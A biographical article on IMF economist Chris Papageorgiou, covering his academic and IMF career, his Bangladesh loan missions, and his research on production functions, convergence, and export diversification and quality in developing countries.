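# Chris Papageorgiou: from university economist to IMF Research Department official

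## Education, university posts and career at the IMF

Chris Papageorgiou is an economist who has spent most of his career at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Washington organisation that monitors its member countries' economies and lends to governments in financial difficulty. He studies economic growth, especially why some poor countries catch up with rich ones and others do not. He and four other IMF economists wrote "Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?", a 2020 paper on whether artificial intelligence could widen the income gap between countries. He also led the IMF's loan talks with the government of Bangladesh.

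Chris Papageorgiou shares a surname and an employer with Evan Papageorgiou, who leads the IMF's work on Sri Lanka. Farzan (2025), in *Papageorgiou Takes Over as IMF Mission Chief In SL*, reported Evan Papageorgiou's appointment in April 2025 under a headline that gave only his surname. Evan Papageorgiou had earlier held the same job for New Zealand and Vanuatu, and he was still leading the Sri Lanka team in June 2026, according to the IMF (2026). For about a year, the two men led IMF missions to different South Asian countries, and at least one IMF statement on Bangladesh used only "Mr. Papageorgiou". The country is the safest way to tell which of them a news report is about.

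### University posts

Papageorgiou earned a BA in economics and a BS in finance from Indiana University of Pennsylvania in May 1992, and a PhD in economics from the University of Pittsburgh in May 1997. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Papageorgiou, 2022) also lists a teaching award he received as a doctoral student and a Mellon fellowship for his last year.

He went straight from Pittsburgh to Louisiana State University, where he became an assistant professor in 1997 and an associate professor in 2003. He won the university's teaching award twice and held the Coca-Cola distinguished professorship from 2003 to 2006. He spent 2004–2005 as a visiting associate professor at the University of Washington in Seattle. Five of the journal articles he published in these years concern production functions, which relate an economy's output to its capital, labour and technology. The others cover related growth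 topics, such as education, trade and the adoption of new technology.

Papageorgiou continued to publish in academic journals after he moved to the IMF in 2006. His 2022 CV lists 49 journal articles, of which eleven appeared before he joined the Fund and 38 afterwards, though he had drafted some of the later ones in Louisiana.

### Posts at the IMF

The table combines the CV with *Chris Papageorgiou*, his staff profile on the IMF's website, and adds his later work on Bangladesh.

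| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2002 | Assistant professor | Louisiana State University |
| 2003–2005 or 2006 | Associate professor | Louisiana State University |
| 2004–2005 | Visiting associate professor | University of Washington, Seattle |
| 2006–2008 or 2009 | Economist | IMF, Research Department |
| 2009–2012 | Senior economist | IMF, Research Department |
| 2013–2015 | Deputy unit chief | IMF, Strategy, Policy, and Review Department |
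| 2016–2017 | Deputy division chief | IMF, Research Department |
| 2018 to about 2024 | Chief, Development Macroeconomics Division | IMF, Research Department |
| 2024 to at least March 2026 | Head of missions to Bangladesh | IMF |

The CV and the IMF profile differ in several places. The associate professorship ends in 2005 on the CV but in 2006 on the profile. The CV is not quite consistent, since its list of awards extends the Coca-Cola chair to 2006. He probably kept the chair until he left for Washington. The documents also differ by a year on his first IMF post, but this matters even less because both list him as a senior economist from 2009.

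A larger gap concerns 2013 to 2017, for which Papageorgiou's CV lists only "Deputy Division Chief", with no department. The profile lists two jobs: deputy unit chief in the Strategy, Policy, and Review Department until 2015, then deputy division chief in the Research Department. The profile is almost certainly right, because an older biography on the Fund's blog, also titled *Chris Papageorgiou*, describes him as a deputy unit chief in the Low Income Unit of the Strategy, Policy, and Review Department. That department works on lending and policy questions that cut across countries, and the unit is concerned with the Fund's poorest members. So he spent three years outside the Research Department, which the CV does not show.

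### The Research Department and the work of a division chief

The Research Department has three main duties, according to *Management of Research in the IMF*, by the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office: helping the Fund's management and Executive Board with "surveillance", the IMF's word for its regular monitoring of members' economies; doing research on matters that concern the Fund; and reviewing other departments' analysis and policy advice. It also prepares the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's main published forecast, and the *External Sector Report*, according to the IMF's 2026 advertisement for a new department head. The head is also the Fund's chief economist. Silvana Tenreyro, a former professor at the London School of Economics and former member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, now holds the post, according to the IMF's *Silvana Tenreyro* (2026).

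The IEO found that a large share of the Fund's research came from outside the Research Department, including from the five "area" departments that deal with countries region by region, and that the Research Department had no authority over what the others studied. The Research Department has several divisions, including World Economic Studies, where IMF economists have often worked. Papageorgiou's division, Development Macroeconomics, studies developing economies.

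That was a neglected field at the IMF when he arrived. The IEO reported that working papers on countries poor enough to qualify for the Fund's low-interest loans, the Extended Credit Facility, rose only from about 8 to 10.5 percent of the total between 1999 and 2008. This was still less than half the share of any other income group. In a survey, 49 percent of IMF staff and 41 percent of officials in member countries said the Fund did too little research on these countries.

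The clearest account of what an IMF division chief does is *Division Chief/Assistant Director (MCM CF)*, a job advertisement for the head of the Capital Flows Division. The chief writes and carries out the division's work plan, decides how to use its staff, shapes its research agenda, advises senior management, and represents the division at conferences and in international working groups. Candidates needed at least 15 years' experience. Papageorgiou's job in Development Macroeconomics differed in its details but presumably involved similar managerial duties, so from 2018 he had a say in what a team of economists studied, as well as writing papers himself.

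### The DFID–IMF programme

Much of the money for this research came from outside the Fund. Britain's Department for International Development (DFID), then the country's aid ministry, paid for an IMF research programme on low-income countries, which Papageorgiou coordinated as division chief. His CV lists seven grants, five of them from DFID.

| Grant | Years | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
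| Data Revisions | 2006–2007 | IMF | $50,000 |
| Clean and Dirty Technologies | 2011–2012 | ZEW, a German research institute | $125,000 |
| Diversification for Growth and Stability | 2012–2014 | IMF–DFID | $300,000 |
| Transformation and Capital Flows in LICs (low-income countries) | 2015–2017 | IMF–DFID | $425,000 |
| Structural Reforms in Developing Economies | 2015–2017 | IMF–DFID | $500,000 |
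| Macroeconomics of Low-Income Countries | 2017–2020 | IMF–DFID | $3,300,000 |
| Macroeconomics of Low-Income Countries | 2020–2025 | IMF–DFID | $3,300,000 |

The five DFID grants account for about $7.8 million of the $8 million total. The early ones each paid for a defined project, and the first covers the years when he and his colleagues built up their work on diversification, the spread of a country's production or exports over more products and sectors. The two large grants have a much broader title and came when he was division chief or about to become one. Each is worth $3.3 million, one over three years (about $1.1 million a year) and the other over five (about $660,000 a year).

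These were budgets for a group, not personal awards. In March 2021 the Fund published "Macroeconomic Research in Low-income Countries", a survey of the programme's results. Papageorgiou's entry in RePEc, an online catalogue of economics research, credits the survey to him and more than ten other IMF economists. His own part in the programme is easiest to trace through the conferences he helped to organise, whose subjects closely match those of the grants. One on diversification and structural transformation in low-income countries was held in Washington in February 2013, and another on managing capital flows in developing economies was held at Victoria Falls in May 2017.

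### Editorial posts

Papageorgiou has edited journals for as long as he has been at the Fund. As co-editor of the *Journal of Macroeconomics* from 2006 to 2013, he wrote introductions to two special issues close to his own research. The first, in 2007, dealt with growth patterns that differ between groups of countries. The second, in 2008, dealt with a family of production functions. He wrote its introduction with the German economist Rainer Klump, with whom he had organised a conference on the subject in Eltville, Germany, in October 2006.

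He became an associate editor of the *European Economic Review* in 2011. He sat on the editorial board of the Fund's own journal from 2007, both under its old name, *IMF Staff Papers*, and after it became the *IMF Economic Review*. His IMF profile also lists him as editor of *IMF Research Perspectives*, a bulletin that presents the Fund's research to a wider public, but someone else has since taken over that post.

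### Country work, Bangladesh and his present position

IMF economists, including those in research, also go on "missions", visits in which a staff team examines a country's economy and discusses policy with its government. According to the blog biography, Papageorgiou has worked on Uganda, Tanzania and the United States. On his profile, he describes leading or joining missions in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and the Western Hemisphere. He drew on some of this work when he co-wrote a 2011 chapter on Tanzania's growth and a 2014 working paper on the recovery of American manufacturing.

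Papageorgiou had a bigger assignment in Bangladesh, which had agreed a $4.7 billion loan programme with the Fund in early 2023. The Fund pays such loans in instalments, and before each one a mission reviews whether the government has kept to the agreed policies. Rahul Anand led the first review in October 2023 (IMF, 2023). By spring 2024 Papageorgiou was leading the team in Dhaka while still head of his research division. He returned in December 2024 (IMF, 2024), when the government asked for about $750 million more.

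Those talks took another five months to settle. In May 2025 the IMF (2025), now calling him "Mission Chief for Bangladesh", announced an agreement between its staff and the government that would release about $1.3 billion. The Executive Board still had to approve it, and Bangladesh first had to act on tax revenue and reform its exchange rate. Papageorgiou returned to Dhaka that autumn but ended the mission without a deal on the next review. In his closing statement, which the IMF (2025) published on 13 November, he called for higher tax revenue, a credible plan for the country's weak banks and more diversified exports. He had been studying export diversification for more than a decade, but the IMF often recommends it, so his research may not explain why he did so here.

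The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 still called Papageorgiou head of the IMF mission on 25 March 2026, in *Bangladesh to get next IMF loan instalment following April assessment* (2026). Bangladesh had by then received $3.64 billion of a programme enlarged to $5.5 billion, and he expected a review visit in April and a payment in June. But by 27 May, when *IMF confirms Bangladesh govt's request for new programme* (2026) appeared, the government had asked for a new loan arrangement to replace the old one, and Ivo Krznar was mission chief. The IMF (2026) published Krznar's statement on the request on 3 June.

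Papageorgiou probably handed over the Development Macroeconomics division in 2024, as the work on Bangladesh grew. His IMF profile still lists him as the division's chief and as editor of *IMF Research Perspectives*, but Petia Topalova's IMF staff page, last updated in February 2025, lists her in both jobs from 2024. Topalova is a trade and development economist who had worked with him on a chapter about globalisation and inequality for the October 2007 *World Economic Outlook*. Her page is the better evidence because his profile is undated and partly out of date. It still describes the AI paper as forthcoming in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, which published it in 2022.

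Papageorgiou's last documented post is mission chief for Bangladesh, which he held in March 2026. RePEc lists him in the IMF's Research Department, but economists maintain their own entries there and his is undated, so it does not show where he has worked since.

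## Research on production functions and the catching up of poor countries

At Louisiana State University, Papageorgiou mostly studied how easily capital can replace labour, and whether this differs between rich and poor countries. Investment gives each worker more machines, buildings and roads. It can keep raising output for a long time if capital easily replaces labour, but otherwise extra machines soon sit idle because there are too few people to run them.

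### The CES production function

Much of Papageorgiou's early work uses a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = A[aK^r + (1−a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output not explained by the quantities of capital and labour. If A doubles, the same inputs produce twice as much. The number a, between zero and one, sets the weight of capital.

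The exponent r determines the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1−r), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital, firms raise the capital they use per worker by s percent. When r is zero, s is one and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = AK^aL^(1−a), the usual choice in growth economics.

An economy with A = 1, a = 0.5, L = 1 and one unit of capital produces one unit of output, whatever the elasticity, and capital and labour each earn half. The table shows what happens when capital rises to four units and each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output.

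| Elasticity (s) | Output | Capital's share of income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 20% | 1.28 |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 67% | 0.75 |

The differences grow as capital accumulates. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 2, however much the country invests. With an elasticity of 1, output can grow without limit, but each extra unit of capital adds less than the one before, and eventually almost nothing. With an elasticity of 2, an extra unit always adds at least 0.25 to output, so investment alone could in principle keep the economy growing forever.

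### Capital and labour in 82 countries

Economists liked the Cobb-Douglas function partly because it keeps the income shares of capital and labour constant, and in practice these shares change slowly. Papageorgiou wrote *A Cross-Country Empirical Investigation of the Aggregate Production Function Specification* (2000) with John Duffy, who taught at the University of Pittsburgh, where Papageorgiou had taken his doctorate. They thought the slow change in shares was a poor reason to assume the function applied everywhere. They repeated Robert Solow's old point that an elasticity of substitution slightly above or below one would also change the shares only slightly, and noted that labour's share differs considerably between countries.

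An elasticity below one makes a poverty trap possible. Duffy and Papageorgiou showed this with the Diamond model, in which people work and save when young and live on their savings when old, so all saving comes out of wages. In their example, where the elasticity is 0.5, a country that starts with more than 0.38 units of capital per worker grows until it has 2.62. A country that starts with less gets poorer because its wages are too low to pay for replacing worn-out capital. The Cobb-Douglas function rules out both this trap and the endless growth that an elasticity above one allows.

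To test which case fitted the facts, Duffy and Papageorgiou used World Bank data on output, capital, working-age population and schooling in 82 countries from 1960 to 1987. They fitted the CES function to all 2,296 observations, then fitted it again with other statistical methods, some of which allowed for lasting differences between countries, such as geography or culture. They measured labour both as the working-age population and as that population adjusted for average years of schooling.

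With unadjusted labour, every full-sample estimate of the elasticity was significantly above one, so they rejected the Cobb-Douglas function. But the estimates depended heavily on the method. The elasticity was about 2.3 in the simplest version and about 1.2 in one that allowed for lasting differences between countries. In the worked example above, output would rise to 2.28 with the higher figure and 2.08 with the lower, compared with 2 under Cobb-Douglas. The schooling-adjusted estimates were less reliable, and some were not statistically significant.

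Even these elasticities did not imply endless growth. At the average country's saving rate, each extra unit of capital would have had to keep adding about 0.48 units of output for investment to outpace depreciation and workforce growth. The estimates using unadjusted labour put the figure at only 0.32 to 0.40.

Duffy and Papageorgiou then divided the countries into four groups by their capital per worker in 1960. The table converts their estimates into elasticities.

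| Capital per worker in 1960 | Countries | Elasticity, unadjusted labour | Elasticity, labour adjusted for schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10,000 | 21 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| $3,000–$10,000 | 20 | 1.10 | No separate estimate |
| $1,000–$3,000 | 18 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| Under $1,000 | 23 | 1.10 | 0.83 |

They concluded that capital replaces labour more easily in the richest countries than in the poorest, and called this the first evidence that the elasticity of substitution between the two changes as a country develops. This difference would also mean that some of the poorest countries could be in poverty traps.

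That evidence is thin. The elasticities of 1.09 and 0.83 differ from one only at the 10 percent significance level, a lenient test, and the contrast disappears without the schooling adjustment. The estimated weight of capital for the second-richest group was 1.6, though it cannot exceed one, and the authors advised against taking the results for the two middle groups too seriously. The rejection of Cobb-Douglas for the full sample is much firmer.

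More broadly, country data rarely show an elasticity directly. If new technology makes capital more productive relative to labour, this can look like easy substitution. Countries may also use quite different technologies. In *Econometrics for Grumblers*, a survey of growth research, Eberhardt and Teal (2009) pointed out that most studies allow for such differences only in TFP. Duffy and Papageorgiou went further by letting the elasticity vary between groups of countries, but 28 years of data were too few to estimate it for each country.

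### Capital and skilled labour

Capital-skill complementarity is the idea that capital replaces unskilled workers more easily than skilled ones. A machine may replace a labourer but need an engineer, for example, and treating all labour as one input hides this difference. If this is right, investment raises the demand for skill, which would help to explain why the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers widened in several rich countries.

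One way to test the hypothesis that capital complements skilled labour more than unskilled labour is to put one CES production function inside another. The inner function combines capital with skilled labour, and the outer function combines the result with unskilled labour. Each function has its own elasticity of substitution, and the hypothesis holds if the outer function's elasticity is higher.

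Duffy and Papageorgiou studied the question with Fidel Perez-Sebastian of the University of Alicante, using data on 73 rich and poor countries over 25 years. In a working paper, *Capital-Skill Complementarity?* (Papageorgiou, Perez Sebastian and Duffy, 2002), they could not reject the view that no such complementarity exists. In the published version, which has the same title (Duffy, Papageorgiou and Perez-Sebastian, 2004), they found "some empirical support" for the hypothesis. Both versions describe a panel of the same size, so the change probably came from the choice of formula, method or definition of skill, which suggests that the support was fragile.

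Others ran into the same problem. *A Nonparametric Examination of Capital-Skill Complementarity* also covers 73 countries but does not assume a particular production function. It again found some support for complementarity, but how much depended on how skilled labour was defined and how the elasticity was measured. *The contribution of schooling in development accounting* cites the 2004 paper when explaining why such elasticities are hard to estimate. With several types of worker, economists can combine the inputs in many ways and easily choose the wrong one. Wages and the supply of skills also affect each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

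Papageorgiou and Viera Chmelarova also tested the hypothesis in *Nonlinearities in Capital-Skill Complementarity* (2005). They found strong evidence for it outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but none among its members. This casts doubt on the hypothesis as an explanation of pay gaps in rich countries, though they admitted that the division into OECD and non-OECD countries was arbitrary.

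Later research has relied more on data from individual firms. In *Capital-Skill Complementarity in Firms and in the Aggregate Economy*, Berlingieri, Boeri and colleagues (2024) used French data and a method that allows for technology favouring skilled workers independently of investment. They found significant economy-wide complementarity, but too little to explain the full rise in demand for skilled workers. Recent studies also find that firms that invest take on more workers but keep the same mix of skills, which Bijnens, Humlum and Vanormelingen (2026) describe as a remaining puzzle in *Integrators*. The 2004 paper may therefore have been right about the direction of the effect, but its country data could not settle the question.

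### Whether easier substitution raises growth

Papageorgiou worked with Kaz Miyagiwa on the theory of the elasticity of substitution. In the standard Solow growth model, people save a fixed share of all income. Easier substitution then raises output in an economy that is building up capital, which raises saving and pays for more capital. Rainer Klump and Olivier de La Grandville had set out this argument in 2000, and Klump later organised the Eltville conference with Papageorgiou.

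Miyagiwa and Papageorgiou's "Elasticity of Substitution and Growth", published in *Economic Theory* in 2003, examines the question in the Diamond model. It uses a "normalised" CES function. This makes economies with different elasticities identical at a chosen starting point, as in the worked example, so any later difference comes from the elasticity alone.

In the Diamond model, easier substitution between capital and labour can slow growth. In the worked example, when capital rises to four units, output is higher with an elasticity of 2 than with an elasticity of 1, but wages are 0.75 instead of 1. If people save only from wages, they save less, and the next generation has less capital to work with. This effect appears only when capital and labour are already fairly easy to substitute. At very low elasticities, easier substitution raises wages, which go from about 1.23 to 1.28 in the example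 when the elasticity rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that people save only from wages. In reality, people and firms also save from profits and rents, and if they save enough of that income, the Solow result holds again. The effect of substitution on growth therefore depends on who receives the income and how much of it they save, but the argument cannot establish which effect is stronger in a given country.

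Miyagiwa and Papageorgiou later asked what determines the elasticity of substitution. They began with a 2003 working paper, *The Elasticity of Substitution, Hicks' Conjectures, and Economic Growth*, and published an article in 2007 in which the elasticity of the whole economy is an outcome of the model instead of a fixed number.

### Lasting co-authors

Papageorgiou has written most of his work with co-authors, often the same ones for many years. The table draws on his RePEc publication list, and its dates include those of working papers.

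| Co-author | Joint work | Years |
|---|---|---|
| John Duffy | Capital, labour and skill | 2000–2004 |
| Fidel Perez-Sebastian | Education, skill, disease and structural change | 1999–2019 |
| Kaz Miyagiwa | Theory of the elasticity of substitution | 2001–2007 |
| Winford Masanjala | The Solow model with a CES function; growth in Africa | 2001–2008 |
| Marianne Saam | CES functions with three inputs; clean and dirty energy | 2005–2017 |
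| Shankha Chakraborty | Disease and economic development | 2005–2016 |
| Theo Eicher | Statistical methods for growth and trade; forecasting crises | 2007–2019 |
| Daniel Henderson and Christopher Parmeter | Growth studies that do not assume a fixed formula | 2008–2013 |
| Paul Johnson | Convergence between countries | 2018–2020 |

Papageorgiou continued to study substitution at the IMF. With different co-authors, he asked how easily clean energy can replace dirty energy, private capital can replace public capital, and women's and men's work can replace each other. The later AI model also includes substitution between robots and workers.

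### Convergence between countries

Papageorgiou and Paul Johnson of Vassar College then reviewed the evidence on whether poor countries are catching up. *What Remains of Cross-Country Convergence?* (Johnson and Papageorgiou, 2020) concluded that developing countries as a group had made no progress in closing the income gap over the previous 50 years. The survey appeared in the *Journal of Economic Literature* and was part of the DFID–IMF programme.

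"Convergence" has several meanings. Absolute convergence means that income gaps disappear whatever a country's starting point. Conditional convergence means that they would disappear between countries with the same saving rates, population growth and other basic characteristics, so a country that saves little may stay poorer permanently. Club convergence means that countries catch up only with others that started in similar conditions. Modest aid can speed up poor countries if all countries are heading for the same income, but if some are in a trap, a small push has no lasting effect and only a large one can get them out.

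Johnson and Papageorgiou's survey found no support for absolute convergence. The spread of average incomes between countries widened from 1960 until the mid-1990s and began to narrow only in the mid to late 2000s. The survey found more support for convergence clubs. From 1960 to 2010, poorer countries grew faster than richer ones within the high-income group and, to some extent, within the middle-income group, but not within the low-income group. The high-income finding needs caution, since a group chosen because its members became rich will tend to leave out countries that failed to catch up.

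Conditional convergence is harder to judge. The usual test is whether countries with lower initial incomes grow faster once other differences are controlled for, and many studies have found that they do. Johnson and Papageorgiou warned that this test has little power to distinguish true convergence from separate convergence clubs. Many of these studies also assumed a Cobb-Douglas production function, an assumption that Duffy and Papageorgiou had criticised in 2000.

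The survey also noted that inequality between the world's people has tended to fall since 2000. This is compatible with its finding on countries, because a comparison of countries gives China the same weight as Togo, while a comparison of individuals weights each country by its population.

Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian criticized the survey before it appeared in print, arguing in the Center for Global Development's *Everything You Know about Cross-Country Convergence Is (Now) Wrong* that "the core facts have changed". Subramanian had written with Papageorgiou on revisions to the Penn World Table, the source of the survey's income figures.

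Those figures partly support the critics. Average growth in low-income countries was negative in the 1980s and 1990s but reached 2.4 percent a year in the 2000s. In that decade, middle-income countries grew 3.4 percent a year and high-income countries 1.7 percent. The later trend does not depend on a single region, since excluding sub-Saharan Africa makes it stronger.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much weight to give the years since 2000. Johnson and Papageorgiou had reasons for caution. High commodity prices had helped many poor exporters, and growth in several of them slowed when prices fell. Among low-income countries, fast growth in one decade had also been almost useless for predicting growth in the next. Johnson told the American Economic Association that there were signs of "a little catch-up", which might not last. The survey's conclusion holds for the half-century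 to 2010 as a whole, but it describes the 2000s poorly, because poor countries on average grew faster than rich ones in that decade.

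## Research at the IMF on diversification and structural transformation

A country that depends on a few exports can quickly get into financial difficulty when their prices fall, and may then need an IMF loan. Deléchat, Melina and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Diversification in Developing Countries*, describe how this happened in Gabon. Oil provided over half of the government's revenue, so when the oil price halved in 2014, the government had to cut spending and borrow. By 2017 it was following a recovery plan under an IMF loan.

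Papageorgiou, a co-author of that paper, has studied diversification since his early years at the Fund and is also interested in its effect on growth. Mining and farming may offer less room than manufacturing for raising productivity or improving products, so countries that stay with them may grow more slowly. But in standard trade theory, countries gain by specialising in what they produce relatively cheaply. The case for diversifying therefore depends on evidence that a narrow range of exports does harm.

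### Diversification in low-income countries

Papageorgiou and Spatafora (2012), in *Economic Diversification in LICs*, gathered such evidence for the world's poorest countries, with money from the DFID–IMF programme. They measured the concentration of exports mainly with the Theil index:

T = (1/N) × the sum, over all N products, of (x/m) × ln(x/m)

Here x is the value of a country's exports of one product, m is the average of x across all N products, and ln is the natural logarithm. A product the country does not export adds nothing to the sum. A higher index means more concentrated exports.

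Suppose there are only four products and two countries, each with exports of $100 million. The first country earns $25 million from each product. Every product equals the average, so the index is zero. The second country earns $85 million from copper and $5 million from each of the others. Copper is 3.4 times the average and each of the others is 0.2 times the average, which gives an index of 0.80. If the second country exported only copper, the index would be 1.39, the maximum for four products. With 800 products, the maximum is about 6.7.

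A country can diversify its exports by adding new products (the extensive margin) or by evening out its sales of existing ones (the intensive margin). Papageorgiou and Spatafora found that low-income countries made little progress on either until about 1995, when many began to diversify, mostly through new products. Across all countries, higher incomes went with more diversified exports, at least up to an income of about $25,000–$30,000 per person.

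They also looked at production for the home market, which earlier studies had often treated separately or measured badly. The IMF's country economists supplied figures on 12 sectors in more than 50 developing countries from 2000 to 2010. Farming's share of output fell over the decade, and construction, wholesale trade and transport took its place more than manufacturing did. Structural transformation, the movement of workers and output out of farming, usually goes through manufacturing.

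To study stability, Papageorgiou and Spatafora identified 61 "diversification spurts", periods of rapid diversification that lasted an average of 13 years, in 51 developing countries since 1962. Growth became 17 percent less volatile on average, and 30 percent less in low-income countries. One likely reason is that the prices of minerals and crops swing more than those of manufactured goods, and often move together. But a country at war or in a debt crisis is unlikely to diversify for 13 years, so peace and competent government could explain both the diversification and the steadier growth.

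The evidence on growth is even harder to interpret. Countries with more diversified exports tended to grow faster later, though the relationship was loose. Growth often accelerated after a diversification spurt, but in the more stable low-income countries diversification also increased after growth had accelerated, possibly because investors start new industries in economies that are already doing well. The authors accepted that infrastructure, institutions or other underlying causes might explain both. They still concluded that IMF advice "must encompass strategies" to help countries diversify, which assumes that diversification itself contributes to growth.

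Their case studies suggest what those strategies might involve. Bangladesh moved quickly from jute into clothing in the 1970s and 1980s, helped by international trade rules that favoured its exports. It then struggled to move beyond clothing, which they blamed on scarce electricity, expensive credit, weak enforcement of contracts and poor governance. Vietnam freed prices, trade and farming in the 1980s, opened up to foreign investors in the 1990s, and moved from textiles into footwear and electronics. Its new exports were also unusually likely to survive. The comparison suggests that continued reform is important, but the two countries differed in many other ways.

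### Whether rich countries specialise again

In 2003 the economists Jean Imbs and Romain Wacziarg reported that countries spread production and employment over more sectors as they grow richer, but concentrate them again at high incomes. Later research found the same pattern in exports. The pattern appears as a hump on a graph of diversification against income, and some economists came to see it as a normal part of development.

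Papageorgiou and Parmeter (2015), in *Export Diversification*, found that the hump in exports was "much less obvious" once they allowed for changes over time. Suppose, for example, that exports everywhere became more concentrated after 2000 for a reason unrelated to income. Most observations of very high incomes come from recent years, so a graph that combined all years would wrongly make it look as if wealth causes countries to specialise again.

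The result weakens the case for a hump but does not rule one out. It matters little for the poorest countries, whose incomes are far below the supposed turning point.

### Export quality

A country can also earn more by improving what it already sells. Henn, Papageorgiou and Spatafora called this the second dimension of diversification in *Quality Upgrading in Developing Countries* (2013). Customs records show the value and quantity of goods but not their quality. Dividing value by quantity gives an average price, or unit value, which the 2012 note used as a rough guide to quality. The note cited a finding that the United States paid 30 times as much for cotton shirts from Japan as for those from the Philippines.

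Prices are an imperfect guide to quality, since a shirt may cost more because the workers who sew it earn more. Distance also affects prices, because high transport costs make it more worthwhile to ship expensive goods than cheap ones. The export-quality dataset therefore adjusts prices for production costs and for the distance between buyer and seller, and treats what remains as quality. It compares each country with the rest of the world in the same year. The measure remains indirect because brand names and market power can still raise prices.

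The first version, *Export Quality in Developing Countries* (2013), covered 178 countries from 1962 to 2010. The final version, *Export Quality in Advanced and Developing Economies* (Henn, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2020), has José Manuel Romero as a fourth author and covers 166 countries and more than 800 products from 1962 to 2014.

The main finding is that poor countries tend to catch up with richer ones in the quality of any given product. According to the 2013 version, this holds even without adjusting for differences in education or institutions, and the gap has largely closed by the time countries reach upper-middle income. Papageorgiou later concluded, with Paul Johnson, that national incomes showed no such general convergence. The two findings are compatible if poor countries export mainly crops and minerals, which offer less scope for improvement than manufactured goods, because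 a country could then match others in the quality of its exports and remain poor.

Quality also rose faster in countries where education and institutions were improving, and faster quality growth went with faster output growth. These are again associations. Some of the catching up may occur because producers whose goods remain low in quality stop exporting and drop out of the data.

Deléchat and colleagues reviewed 138 IMF analyses of diversification and found that about 40 percent used the Fund's data on export diversification and quality.

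### Services exports

Most of this work concerned goods, partly because data on trade in services were poor. In *World Trade in Services* (2017), Loungani, Mishra and colleagues, including Papageorgiou, assembled figures for 192 countries from 1970 to 2014. By the end of the period, services made up about a quarter of world trade, and in many countries services exports were catching up with goods exports.

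In the blog post *Services Exports Open a New Path to Prosperity*, Loungani, Papageorgiou and Wang (2017) gave cheaper telecommunications and broadband as reasons for the growth of world trade in services. A company can now sell insurance or a medical diagnosis to a customer thousands of miles away. They presented this as an opportunity for developing countries, but that growth does not show that poor countries can win much of the trade, or that it would employ many of their people.

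### Whether poor countries still need manufacturing

Papageorgiou and three co-authors took up that question in *Rethinking Development Policy* (Atolia, Loungani et al., 2018), a version of which appeared in *World Development* in 2020. The paper starts from the traditional path out of poverty, in which workers leave farms for factories and later move into services. Average productivity rises because manufacturing is normally the most productive sector and farming the least.

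Economists disagree about what starts this process. W. Arthur Lewis thought poor countries had more farm workers than they needed, so creating jobs elsewhere would be enough. Theodore Schultz thought farming had to become more productive first, as it did in much of Asia during the green revolution, when new crop varieties raised yields. Both arguments rely on people spending a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, so that a more productive farm sector needs fewer workers.

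The path has become harder to follow. In many countries, manufacturing's share of jobs and output now peaks at a lower level than it did in the countries that industrialised earlier, and at a lower income. The economist Dani Rodrik calls this "premature deindustrialization". Atolia and colleagues give several reasons:

- Many countries compete to supply manufactured goods, for which world demand is fairly stable.
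- Middle-income countries such as Brazil, Malaysia and Mexico have not moved on to more advanced products, so they still occupy the markets that newcomers would need.
- Some poor countries lack the infrastructure and institutions that attract foreign capital, technology and skills.
- Globalisation magnifies these differences, since investment goes to the countries that are already better prepared.

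The authors support this account with the histories of Ghana, Nigeria and Botswana, which they contrast with Vietnam's success. These histories make the explanation plausible but cannot show how much each cause contributed.

The 2018 paper mentions a "technological revolution" alongside globalisation as a challenge to the old path, but it has no section on automation and does not include automation in its main explanation of premature deindustrialisation. Papageorgiou's AI papers deal with the threat from automation.

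Those who still favour manufacturing can point to Rodrik's evidence that poor countries' industries tend to catch up with rich countries' in productivity, even where the economy as a whole does not. Factories can also export, so they can grow far beyond a small home market, and they can employ large numbers of people with little schooling, which software companies cannot. Vietnam shows that a latecomer could still develop this way. But if world demand is limited, one country's success leaves less of the market for others.

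India is the main test of growth led by services. Deléchat and colleagues reported that services' share of its output rose by nearly 20 percentage points between 1990 and 2018, with rapid growth in software and business services. These industries drew on a pool of English-speaking graduates that most poor countries do not have, and they created relatively few jobs. Atolia and colleagues concluded that advanced services could produce strong growth, but that nobody had yet shown they could move large numbers of workers into better jobs.

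They therefore thought that countries at an early stage had few promising choices, and that few, if any, could follow the traditional route. They recommended patient public policy to build technology, skills and innovation. This conclusion is cautious and more pessimistic than the blog post on services exports that Loungani and Papageorgiou had written the year before.

Papageorgiou's other work on development policy includes an index of how efficiently governments manage public investment, several papers on market reforms, and research on how small and disaster-prone countries can prepare for natural disasters. With Alberto Alesina and others, he examined how reforms affect governments' chances in elections.

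### Broad-based and industrial policies

By July 2024, when the IMF published Deléchat and colleagues' paper, many governments had returned to industrial policy, which supports chosen industries through subsidies, tax breaks or cheap loans. The paper compares industrial policy with broad-based policies that help every industry, such as better schools, roads and courts.

The best argument for industrial policy is that some industries cannot start by themselves. An electronics factory needs specialised suppliers and trained workers, but suppliers will not invest and workers will not train until there is a factory. A government can bring the factory, suppliers and workers together. *Industrial Policy for Growth and Diversification*, an IMF paper from 2022, likewise held that a successful strategy should deal with failures in particular sectors as well as a poor general business climate. But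 governments may choose badly, or companies may lobby to keep their subsidies.

The 2024 paper examines six countries.

| Country and period | Main policies | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica, 1980–2018 | Freer trade, education and health, tax-free export zones, an agency to attract foreign companies | Commodities fell from 65% to 26% of exports |
| Gabon, mid-1990s to 2021 | Tax breaks and special zones for new industries, transport | Growth in wood, manganese and palm oil, but tax breaks cost 4–5% of GDP |
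| Georgia, 2003–2014 | Less corruption, freer trade, better transport | Services reached two-thirds of output, but goods exports stayed concentrated |
| India, early 1990s to 2018 | Freer trade and investment, higher education, software parks with tax breaks | Rapid growth in services exports, but few jobs |
| Senegal, from 2014 | Infrastructure, legal reform, tax breaks for chosen sectors | Growth of 6% a year in 2014–2018, but a smaller share for manufacturing |
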